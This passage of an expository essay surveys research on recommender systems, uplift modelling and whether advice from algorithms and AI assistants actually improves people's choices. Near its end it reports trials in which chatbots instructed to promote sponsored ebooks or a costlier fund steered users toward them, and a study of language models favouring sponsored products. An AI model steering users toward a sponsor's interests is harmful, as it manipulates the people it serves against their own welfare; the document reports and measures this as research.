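| Inferior chargers | 49% |

Good recommendations hardly improved on unaided choice, because most people avoided the inferior chargers anyway, but bad recommendations did a lot of harm. If we take the figures at face value, a recommender that picked inferior chargers more than about one time in 50 would have led to worse choices than no recommender. This estimate counts only plainly bad choices, and good recommendations may also have saved people effort or helped them choose between the better chargers.

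A larger experiment with 533 people had much the same result. Of those who received inferior recommendations, 45% chose an inferior charger, compared with 6.3% of those who received none. Listing nine features of each charger instead of two made little difference, so the amount of information does not explain the result.

People even gave up better choices they had already made. In an experiment with headphones, some participants picked a pair before seeing a recommendation. Among those then shown an inferior recommendation, 77% had first picked the best pair, but only 60% chose it after seeing the recommendation. Two participants, drawn at random, received the headphones they had chosen, so participants had some reason to choose carefully.

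Banker and Khetani argue that people defer when they think the algorithm knows more about the product than they do. In a fourth experiment, 120 people imagined having a muscle injury and chose a treatment. Among those with no practice at comparing the treatments, 76% followed a system described as highly developed, and 50% followed one described as new. After ten practice comparisons, people were no more likely to follow the system described as highly developed than the one described as new. This experiment is weaker evidence of harm because the supposedly inferior option, a $120 visit to a physiotherapist, could be a reasonable choice.

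Reading an article about fake news reduced the share of people who chose an inferior charger from 35% to 18% on a suspicious-looking website, but made no detectable difference on an ordinary one. Such warnings may therefore not protect people on the sites they trust most.

Following a recommendation is often sensible. Someone who knows little about chargers might assume that the algorithm uses information missing from the table, and outside the laboratory they might be right. Banker and Khetani also cite a 2004 study in which people reacted against inferior recommendations from experts and chose better as a result. Their own experiments show that people can follow bad advice even when a better option is visible, but they don't measure how often real services give such advice.

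### Why would a seller recommend a poor match?

A seller sometimes earns more by recommending the wrong product. In Schleef's lottery experiment, the platform algorithm left participants worse off, and a company paying out the winnings would have profited from using it. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) cites a newspaper report that Amazon changed its product search in 2018 to favour items that earned it more.

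Peitz and Sobolev show that a seller can profit from this practice even when customers know exactly how often it happens. In their model, a single firm sells a new product to two kinds of customer. Flexible customers value it the same whatever its details. Picky customers value it highly if it suits them and very little if it doesn't, and only the firm can tell in advance whether it will.

Suppose a running shoe costs €75 to make and the firm sells it for €90. There are 100 customers, and the shoe suits the feet of half of the picky ones.

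| Customers | Number | Worth of the shoe to each | Number who buy | Result for each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 70 | €90 | 70 | €0 |
| Picky, shoe suits them | 15 | €110 | 15 | +€20 |
| Picky, shoe does not suit them | 15 | €30 | 5 | −€60 |

An honest firm would recommend the shoe only to the 15 picky customers it suits. It would sell 85 pairs and make €1,275. This firm also recommends it to five picky customers it doesn't suit, sells 90 pairs and makes €1,350. The picky customers still follow the recommendation because it is right three times in four, so the shoe is worth €90 to them on average (0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30).

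If v_h is the worth of a good match, v_l the worth of a bad one and v_m the worth to a flexible customer, the share of bad matches that get a recommendation is

β = (v_h − v_m) ÷ (v_m − v_l)

In the example this is 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. If the firm recommended the shoe to more of them, its average worth to picky customers would fall below €90 and they would stop buying.

The five badly matched buyers lose €300 in total, which is what the 15 well-matched buyers gain. Customers as a group are therefore no worse off than if they had bought nothing, but they are €300 worse off than with honest recommendations at the same price. The firm makes only €75 from the five buyers' loss. The other €225 is wasted, because each of the five pairs costs the firm €75 but is worth only €30 to its owner.

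The average gain falls no lower than zero only because customers know how far to trust the firm. If they believed every recommendation was honest, the firm could recommend the shoe to all 15 customers it doesn't suit. Those customers would lose €900 in total, and picky customers as a group would end up €600 worse off than with no recommendations. The experiments by Banker and Khetani suggest that some people would trust such recommendations too much.

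If regulators required honest recommendations, customers in this example would gain the full €300. But Peitz and Sobolev find that such a rule can backfire when more customers are picky. Suppose 55 of the 100 customers are picky, and the firm has a second sales channel that is €10 less convenient for each customer. Without the rule, the firm still inflates its recommendations, which wastes about €410. With the rule, the firm makes more money by raising the price in its main shop to €110 and selling to the 45 flexible customers for €80 through the less convenient channel. The inconvenience to those 45 customers totals €450, slightly more than the waste the rule prevents.

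But the firm bears the extra cost. Customers get no surplus either way, and in the model the rule never makes them worse off as a group. The rule backfires in a wider range of cases when a marketplace makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the prices.

In *Recommenders' Originals*, Aridor and Goncalves (2022) find in a theoretical model that consumers can be worse off when a platform recommends its own products, as a streaming service does with films it has produced, even though those products add competition. In the model, requiring unbiased recommendations raises welfare if the platform can earn enough from the market, but causes significant welfare losses if it can't.

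Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models in a setting where they favoured sponsored products. Adding a request of about thirty tokens, or a sentence or two, removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The paper describes that case as the one that matters most for policy.

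## How can a system pick recommendations for the difference they make?

Bodapati (2008), in *Recommendation systems with purchase data*, argued that a firm should rank products by how much a recommendation would raise the customer's probability of buying them (the uplift), rather than by how likely the customer is to buy them.

*Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a customer who has a 95% chance of buying bottled water if the shop recommends it, and a 50% chance of buying an energy drink if the shop recommends that. Without a recommendation, the chances are 90% and 20%. Recommending the energy drink therefore adds more sales, 30 per 100 such customers compared with 5 for the water. The survey also describes a model that learns from purchases made both with and without a recommendation. A purchase without one shows that the customer already knew about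 the product and wanted it, while a purchase after one may show only that they wanted it once they knew about it.

### Persuadables and sleeping dogs

Marketers who model uplift usually divide people into four groups. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 listeners and one album, but the effects come from Verbeke's *Uplift tutorial Part 2*.

| Group | Listeners | Play it without a recommendation? | Play it with one? | Effect on each |
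|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers ("sure things") | 200 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Persuadables | 100 | No | Yes | +1 |
| Lost causes | 660 | No | No | 0 |
| Sleeping dogs | 40 | Yes | No | −1 |

Recommending the album to everyone raises the number of listeners who play it from 240 to 300. Recommending it only to the persuadables would raise the number to 340.

Sleeping dogs are people whom a recommendation makes less likely to choose the recommended item. The term comes from efforts to keep customers. For example, a phone company might email someone who has forgotten about an expensive contract and prompt them to cancel it.

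As in the MovieLens trial, a service cannot tell which group a particular listener is in. But it can estimate the average uplift among listeners with similar records, which is the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. Here that is 10% − 4%, or 6 percentage points.

### Learning a difference that nobody observes

An ordinary model learns from examples that include the right answer, such as whether a listener played the album, but no record includes the uplift, which is the difference the recommendation made. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2016) therefore stresses the need for randomised data.

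The simplest method trains one model on people who got the recommendation and another on people who did not, then estimates the uplift by subtracting the second model's prediction from the first's. Suppose the true probabilities for some group are 12% with the recommendation and 10% without it, and each model is typically off by 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the estimated uplift is typically off by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. That is more than the true uplift of 2 points, even though either prediction might be good enough by itself.

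More generally, if σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical errors of the two predictions and r is the correlation between them,

error in the uplift = √(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2rσ₁σ₀)

Subtraction cancels the errors that both models share. If r is 0.8, the error in the example falls to about 0.95 points. This is one reason to use a single neural network with two outputs, one for each condition. The outputs share most of the network, so their errors are more likely to be alike.

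Gutierrez and Gérardy add that separate models can miss the weaker signs of who responds, because each is built to predict the outcome. For example, in a LinkedIn test reported in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026) removed a set of member features from their shared network. The network then ranked a random person who acted above a random person who did not 83% of the time, down from 86%. Yet the basic version of the model ranked people by uplift no worse, and perhaps slightly better. The features may have helped predict who would act, but not who would act because of a promotion.

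It is also possible to predict uplift with one model. Label a person 1 if they got the recommendation and played the album, or if they did not get it and did not play it. Label everyone else 0. If a fair coin decided who got the recommendation, then

uplift = 2 × (probability that the label is 1) − 1

In the example, the label is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.51, which gives the correct uplift of 0.02. But the model has to distinguish 51% from 50%, so the estimate is still very sensitive to noise.

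Checking an uplift model is difficult for the same reason. Evaluators typically rank people by predicted uplift, split the ranking into tenths, and within each tenth compare people who got the recommendation with people who didn't. In a trial of 10,000 people, each tenth has about 500 people in each condition. If 10% of people respond, chance alone will typically shift the measured difference by about 1.9 percentage points. Bokelmann (2022), in *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data*, finds that this noise makes the usual scores partly arbitrary. To reduce it, the paper adjusts outcomes statistically before calculating the score, for instance by removing the part of each outcome that can be predicted from the person's record.

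### When an unprompted purchase counts against an item

A recommender usually has to rank items for one person. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) does this by scoring each purchase in the log. If P is the probability that the shop recommended the item to that customer, a purchase after a recommendation scores +1/P, and a purchase without one scores −1/(1 − P). Items the customer did not buy score zero.

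Suppose the shop recommends tahini to Paul in 10 weeks out of 20, chosen at random. He buys it in 4 of the weeks with a recommendation and 1 of the weeks without. Because P is 0.5, each purchase with a recommendation counts as +2 and each purchase without one counts as −2. The total is 4 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 6, or an average of 0.3 over the 20 weeks, which is the difference between his 40% and 10% purchase rates. The unprompted purchase counts against recommending tahini, whereas the ordinary offline test would treat it as showing that tahini was the right item to recommend.

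Sato and colleagues tested the method on simulated customers based on 93 weeks of purchases by 2,500 users at a retailer. They treated products featured in the weekly mailer as recommended. The table shows the average uplift from each method's top ten products. The columns differ in how the shop had chosen its past recommendations.

| What the method ranks by | Past recommendations followed the mailer | Past recommendations matched tastes |
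|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| Predicted purchases | 0.043 | 0.204 |
| Predicted purchases if recommended | 0.087 | 0.271 |
| Estimated uplift | 0.090 | 0.267 |

An average uplift of 0.090 means recommending all ten products would cause about 0.9 extra purchases. With the mailer data, ranking by uplift caused about twice as many extra purchases as ranking by predicted purchases. With the taste-matched data, predicting what people would buy if recommended did slightly better than estimating uplift, even though uplift was the goal. The shop almost never recommended some products there, so a few purchases received very large weights. Sato and colleagues limited the weights to reduce this problem. They also tuned every method using the true effects, which a real shop cannot see.

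When a system picks recommendations for the difference they make, purchases of recommended items may fall even when total purchases rise, because the system stops recommending things people would buy anyway. A team that judges its recommender by clicks on recommendations could therefore reject an improvement.

### Two tests in live services

Wei and colleagues tested an uplift system on marketing in LinkedIn's feed. It replaced two models that predicted members' responses, and it could send a member nothing if it predicted no benefit. Over eight weeks, it raised the company's main measure of long-term value by 7.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31% to 14.09%, so the true improvement could be very small.

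In an earlier test, the new system delivered fewer promotions than the old one, which made it look worse on total bookings. The team then required both systems to deliver similar amounts at similar cost. The 7.2% therefore reflects a better choice of promotions and recipients, not the benefit of sending fewer. Like Netflix's recommender, the system makes some of its choices partly at random so it can learn from the results.

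Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if an item disappeared and the next-best one took its place. They do this by reweighting records of partly random choices, as in the earlier example of fans and newcomers. In 11 trials where Netflix removed rows of titles from the home page, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects.

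Guo and colleagues calculate an item's overall value by multiplying what it adds when it is eligible to appear by how often it is eligible. Suppose a row of opera recordings adds 5 minutes of viewing a day for each of the 2% of users who could see it, and a comedy row adds 0.2 minutes for each of 90% of users. Averaged over all users, the opera row is worth 0.1 minutes a day and the comedy row 0.18, although the opera row adds far more for each user who could see it.

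### Why Spotify could not subtract

Vlontzos and colleagues, the Spotify team that withheld recommendations from likely always-takers, also used a network with two outputs. One predicts whether a listener will play an item after seeing it recommended, and the other predicts whether the listener will play it without a recommendation. The team trained the second output on holdback data that Spotify already collected for other purposes, so they didn't need a new experiment.

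Subtracting one output from the other should have given the uplift, but Spotify had counted plays over different periods. When a listener saw a recommendation, a play counted only if it came within minutes or hours. In the holdback, a play counted if it came within two days, because people take longer to find things by themselves.

Suppose a fan has a 40% chance of playing a new album within two days without a recommendation and a 45% chance with one, so the true uplift is 5 points. Only 25% of fans play it within a few hours of seeing the recommendation. Subtracting the two-day rate without a recommendation from this 25% gives −15 points, as if the recommendation had put fans off. Counting plays for two days in both groups would fix this, but it would also include more plays that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

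The groups also differed in who was in them, because the holdback records began when Spotify's servers would have sent a recommendation, while the other records began when one appeared on a screen. Counts of these two events differed by about 30%, partly because of loading delays.

Vlontzos and colleagues therefore used a rule with two cut-offs. If p₁ is the predicted chance of a prompted play and p₀ the predicted chance of an unprompted one, the system recommends the item only when

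p₁ ≥ θ₁ and p₀ ≤ θ₀

Here is how the rule would work with invented cut-offs of 10% for θ₁ and 30% for θ₀.

| Listener | p₁ | p₀ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen fan | 25% | 40% | Withhold |
| Occasional listener | 15% | 5% | Recommend |
| Listener who dislikes the genre | 2% | 1% | Withhold |

The rule avoids the faulty subtraction, but it only approximates uplift. Even if both figures covered the same two days, the rule would withhold the album from someone whose chance would rise from 35% to 80% and recommend it to someone whose chance would rise only from 11% to 12%.

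In the live test described earlier, adding the cut-off for unprompted plays removed about 7% of recommendations without a detectable drop in listening to recommended content. Spotify's checks on listener satisfaction showed no significant change either. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that the other 93% of the production model's recommendations were already incremental, because those listeners would not have found the content on their own.

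The test can't support that figure, partly because the team chose the cut-offs to reach a target reduction. Listeners below the cut-off, who kept their recommendations, might also have played the item without one. If their average chance of doing so was 10%, 93 of every 930 would have played it anyway. A recommendation also makes no difference to someone who ignores it. If 50 in every 1,000 recommendations were followed by a play, no more than about 50 could have caused one. The test also compared two versions of the new model, while the claim is about the old model.

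Spotify could get a better answer from the holdback itself. It could take the people in the holdback to whom the production model would have recommended an item, count how many played that item within two days, and compare that with how many similar people who got the recommendation played it over the same two days.

### Which students to remind

The student reminders mentioned earlier show more clearly how choosing by prediction differs from choosing by effect. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess analyse two trials with over 53,000 community-college students at the City University of New York. The university randomly chose which students would get extra texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid by a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from about 37%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from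 about 38%.

The researchers then used the 2017 data to ask which students the university should choose if it could remind only half of them.

| Students reminded | Share of the benefit from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | Less than a third |
| A random half | About half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| The half chosen by a model that favours middling chances | About 75% (67–84%) |

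The estimated effects in the third row came from a causal forest. This method repeatedly splits students by characteristics such as age and grades, then compares students who got a reminder with those who didn't within each group. Its estimates were noisy and exaggerated the differences between students. A 10-point difference in the estimates corresponded to a real difference of about 7.6 points on average.

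The model in the last row is much simpler. It predicts each student's chance of filing using data from students who got no extra reminders, then assumes, like the swimming-pool model, that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The experiment is needed for little more than estimating that factor, which is far easier than estimating a separate effect for every kind of student. The model ranks students with middling chances of filing first and those least likely to file last. Its interval overlaps with the causal forest's, so its advantage may be small.

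A prediction of what people will do unprompted can therefore be an excellent basis for choosing the people whom a reminder will affect most, but the university needed an experiment to learn how to use it. Before the trial, reminding the students most at risk of missing the deadline would have sounded as sensible as reminding those who were nearly ready to file. One reason that reminding the most at-risk students fails may be that some of the students least likely to file had already left college. Reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

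The university was choosing which people should get a message, while a recommender usually chooses which items to show one person. Reminding one student doesn't stop another from filing, but suggesting a film may stop someone from watching a different one. The uplift of a list can therefore be much smaller than the sum of its items' uplifts. Similarly, a promotion on a shopping platform may only move a sale from one seller to another. *CanniUplift* (2026) corrects for this. In a test in October 2025, its model increased the extra sales that promotions brought to the whole platform by 4.08%, while marketing costs fell by 2.45%.

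### What would it take to optimise the gain?

Applying for financial aid is nearly always worthwhile for a student who plans to stay in college, so an increase in applications is a fair measure of benefit. Most uplift systems measure outcomes that are less clearly good for the user. LinkedIn's system optimizes for value to the company, and *CanniUplift* optimizes for sales. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) reports tests at Kuaishou in which uplift models raised total time in the app by 0.044% at one stage of the system and 0.073% at another. These results don't show whether users were glad of the extra time. In the film example, a perfect uplift model would still choose clip C, which has the highest uplift of the three suggestions but a negative gain.

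The method needs little change, because the gain from a recommendation is its uplift in the user's welfare. A service could run a randomised trial and train the model on users' own ratings of their evenings, including evenings when they turned the suggestion down or closed the app. The model would not have to predict what each user would otherwise have watched, because ratings from users who got no suggestion show how evenings turn out without one.

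The main difficulty is getting enough ratings. Suppose people rate their evening from 0 to 10, and ratings typically vary by 2 points. Using the earlier standard for sample sizes, the number of answers needed in each group is

n = 16 × 2² ÷ (gain)²

To detect film B's gain of 0.65, the service needs about 150 answers with the suggestion and 150 without. To detect film A's gain of 0.15, it needs about 2,800 of each. Measuring gains as small as film A's separately for 7,000 titles and ten kinds of user would take about 200 million answers from people who got a suggestion, plus more from the comparison groups.

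A service would have to pool information across similar titles and users, as recommenders already do. It could also survey a small sample of users and infer other users' ratings from their behaviour, much as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. But the link between behaviour and ratings may weaken once the system optimises for that behaviour. If people who finish films tend to report better evenings, the system may learn to recommend short films. The service would need to keep asking random samples of users whether their evenings were improving.

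### Who gets the attention?

A system that chooses by uplift sends recommendations to the people whose behaviour is easiest to change. On a music service, these may be newcomers who have never heard of an artist they would love. The artist's existing fans then lose an alert that saved them from checking for new releases. That saved effort is part of the gain, but a system that optimised uplift in plays would not count it.

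A shop that gives discount coupons only to people who would not otherwise buy will charge its most loyal customers full price.

People can also be easy to influence because they find something hard to resist. Suppose one user accepts clip C 80% of the time and another accepts it 20% of the time, and each acceptance leaves them 1.7 points worse off on average. Suggesting the clip then leaves the first user an average of 1.36 points worse off per evening and the second 0.34. A system that ranks users by uplift will show the clip to the first user, so targeting uplift more accurately increases the harm.

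Even when the change is good for people, choosing by uplift can neglect those who need it most. Suppose a reminder raises the filing rate by 4 percentage points among students who are nearly ready to file and by 2 points among students who are unlikely to file. If financial aid is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to each student in the first group and $3,000 to each in the second, a reminder is worth an average of $40 to students in the first group and $60 to those in the second. Ranking students by this average gain instead of by uplift would put the second group first.

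Athey and her co-authors acknowledge that a university may care more about helping students with a low chance of filing, and they suggest giving those students' outcomes more weight. They also suggest using the estimates to identify the students the reminders don't help, so the university can design something better for them. For example, a student who has dropped out may need a conversation about coming back.

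## Does the argument hold for advice to professionals and from AI assistants?

Many professional decisions have a right answer, so professional advice is a cleaner test of the argument than film recommendations are. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and researchers can show the same X-ray to doctors with and without diagnostic software. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the gain from the software is the share of correct decisions with it minus the share without it, plus any effort saved.

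Researchers often also look for complementarity, where a person with advice does better than either the person or the algorithm alone. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the software 90%, and the doctor using the software 86%. The gain is 6 percentage points, but there is no complementarity, because patients would do better if the software decided.

### The less accurate adviser

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications. The officer gets all 80 routine ones right but only 5 of the 20 unusual ones, for a total of 85 correct decisions. One adviser comments only on the routine applications and is right 90% of the time. Another comments only on the unusual ones and is right 75% of the time.

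| Adviser | Correct decisions if the officer always follows the advice | If the officer follows half of it, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases, 90% right | 77 | 81 |
| Unusual cases, 75% right | 95 | 90 |

The more accurate adviser can only do harm, because even an officer who ignores all its mistakes gets no more than 85 decisions right. The less accurate adviser adds 10 correct decisions if the officer always follows it. If that adviser had to decide all 100 applications and got 75 right, the pair would also show complementarity, since their 95 correct decisions together is more than either the officer's 85 or the adviser's 75.

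McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a company whose software advises a manager on hiring. The software and the manager may know different things about an applicant. The software can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. The manager then either complies or ignores the advice. (The model assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the software recommends.) The cost of mistakes splits accordingly:

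expected loss = P(comply) × (average loss from the recommended decisions) + P(not comply) × (average loss from the manager's own decisions)

The second part includes applicants for whom the software made no recommendation. If the software doesn't change the manager's own decisions, the gain comes entirely from the applicants for whom the manager follows its recommendation.

An algorithm trained only for its own accuracy is trained as though the manager will follow its advice on every applicant. But its accuracy makes no difference when the manager ignores it, so the best advice is the advice that works best for the applicants on whom the manager will follow it.

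### Twenty-five hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this online with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. All 10 engineers were good hires, as were 6 of the 10 sales applicants and 2 of the 5 communications applicants. Participants could see the role, while the algorithm could see only a personality type, from A to E. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right. Participants could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct.

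The researchers gave a control group no recommendations and assigned everyone else to one of four algorithms. Each algorithm was the best for people who behave in a particular way.

| Algorithm | Best for people who | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Follow all advice, and guess if there is none | 76.2% |
| Triage | Follow all advice, and use the role well if there is none | 78.8% |
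| Complementary | Ignore advice on engineers, follow the rest, and guess if there is none | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage | Ignore advice on engineers, follow the rest, and use the role well if there is none | 80.1% |

The Predictive and Complementary algorithms differ only on type E. Three of the five type-E applicants are good, so the Predictive algorithm recommends hiring type E. But two of those three are engineers, whom people will hire anyway. Only one of the other three type-E applicants is good, so the Complementary algorithm recommends against hiring type E. Someone who always followed the Complementary algorithm would be right 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the Predictive algorithm. But participants mostly overrode the Complementary algorithm for engineers, and made over 5 percentage points more correct decisions with it.

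No algorithm could get more than 76% right on its own. Participants with the Predictive algorithm only matched that figure, but those with the other three beat it and so achieved complementarity.

Advice could have helped considerably, because unaided participants made poor use of the applicant's role. They seem to have hired about 60% of sales applicants, matching the share who were good, when hiring all of them would have been better. Someone who hires 60% of them at random makes the right decision only 52% of the time.

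The experiment made it unusually easy to use advice well. Participants had an explanation of their algorithm and a chart showing how role and personality type determined who was good. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and in this group most of the differences between algorithms were too uncertain to detect. A perfectly rational person would have done best with Complementary Triage, making one mistake in 25, but participants did no better with it than with the simpler Complementary algorithm.

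### Learning from people's mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess knew what information their participants had, but a company rarely knows this about its managers. It may still have records of applicants, of managers' unaided decisions and of how the applicants turned out. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that an algorithm should use such records to learn where managers make mistakes, as well as which applicants are good.

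In the control group, 43% of decisions to hire a type-A applicant were mistakes. For every 100 such decisions, a recommendation not to hire could correct up to 43 and spoil up to 57. If people are equally likely to comply whether they are right or wrong, the algorithm should make no recommendation. But people may comply more often when they would have been wrong, because those tend to be the cases they are unsure about. If they comply 40% of the time when wrong and 20% when right, the recommendation corrects about 17 of the 100 decisions and spoils about 11.

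The best advice therefore depends on when people follow it, which records of decisions made without advice can't show. When applied to the control group's decisions, the method produces the Predictive algorithm under a moderate assumption about compliance and the Complementary algorithm under a stronger one. The company would need a trial to learn which assumption was right, much as the university did to learn which students to remind.

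### How often does advice help?

McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 papers that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the papers. Those studies predate today's chatbots, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and compare them with their 2024 analysis of mostly older systems. The table gives differences in performance in standard deviations.

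| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than roughly 70% of people without it. Measured by the gain, AI assistance usually helps, at least in experiments. On average, it fails only the stricter standard of complementarity, which matters when someone could let the AI decide instead of using it as an adviser.

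In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people benefited much more from its help when it was better at the task than they were, so accuracy still matters a great deal for advice. People also did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the hiring experiment, but the comparison does not show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measure of how the AI performed alone, and the results vary widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

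Complementarity does occur outside the hiring game. In an experiment on managing stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.534 for people working with a language model, about 10% higher than the better of the two working alone. The people working without the language model already had recommendations from a conventional algorithm, so the result shows what the language model added to those recommendations.

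### Good medical advice, little change in outcomes

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, often without a doctor to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI system that checked their notes and suggested changes.

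Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated the advice in about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers with the system also wrote better notes and treatment plans. But they followed the advice in full in only 20% of the reviewed cases and in part in another 57%. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

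After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimate that the system prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. Failures were rare, so the trial was too small to establish whether the system prevents them. At a cost of about 4 cents per patient, even 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would be a substantial benefit.

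Members of the public had more trouble using medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance.

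Information was lost at two points. People often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a model mentioned one, many people didn't include it in their answers. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a test of medical knowledge doesn't measure either loss, just as an offline test doesn't measure how a recommendation changes what the user chooses.

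### Following advice without feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial that measured whether people followed an AI's advice and how they felt afterwards (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

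Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Over 60% followed it even when it was about a consequential matter. Yet their wellbeing was no better than the control group's, and right after the conversation it had been slightly worse.

People who said they had followed the advice reported higher wellbeing than those who hadn't, but the difference was at least as large among people who had followed advice about their hobbies. It may therefore reflect the kind of person who acts on advice. Without the hobby group as a control, researchers might have attributed the difference to the advice. Personalising the conversation raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved wellbeing slightly compared with unpersonalised advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies.

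The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It shows only that discussing a problem did no more for people's wellbeing than discussing a hobby. The trial also relied on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice, and a general wellbeing score may miss a small benefit, such as a better night's sleep.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice from AI. It compared only personalised and non-personalised models, so it can't show how the advice itself affected anyone's relationships. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever model they had.

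### Shopping with and without a chatbot

Two trials from 2026 compare chatbots with ordinary search. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend. Participants then chose between the ticket and various sums of money, and one in 20 received what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

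| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People who had only chat took longer and were less satisfied than people who had only filters. The difference in value between these two groups could be due to chance, as could every difference between having filters alone and having both. The trial found no clear gain from adding a chatbot and some harm from removing the filters. Without a menu, people asked for what they assumed was on offer, so they searched too narrowly or for events that didn't exist. People looking for a particular artist or team did as well with chat as without it.

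More advanced models did no better, but this is weak evidence about what they could do, because the same software found and ranked the events in every case. The models differed only in how they described the results.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the other trial, in which 2,012 people chose an ebook. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. But when offered $1 instead of their book, people in all groups were about equally likely to keep the book.

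The chatbot had a large uplift and no detectable effect on value. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, and the trial doesn't show what happens when a company promotes books that suit readers badly. The measure also can't distinguish a book worth $2 to someone from one worth $10. After learning which books the chatbot had been promoting, about 5% of people in that group switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar.

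In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so there was a clear right answer. If someone invests €100 a month, one fund takes €1 from each payment and 6% of the final value, leaving 99 × 0.94 = 93.06% of what the money would otherwise have grown to. The other takes €4 and 2%, leaving 96 × 0.98 = 94.08%. The second fund is better however the market performs, though few people would see this at a glance.

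A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. On these figures, a chatbot has to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to do more good than harm. Telling people that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Advice from other participants, who earned a commission, had smaller effects in both directions.

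A chatbot can rank products correctly and still leave someone worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows this in a theoretical model where the other products on a shortlist affect how much weight shoppers give to price. Suppose the best product for someone costs €12 more than the only alternative on the list and is worth €15 more to them. If the comparison makes the price difference stand out, they may choose the cheaper product and end up €3 worse off. They might have chosen the best product if it had been listed with a different alternative.

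### When the agent does the buying

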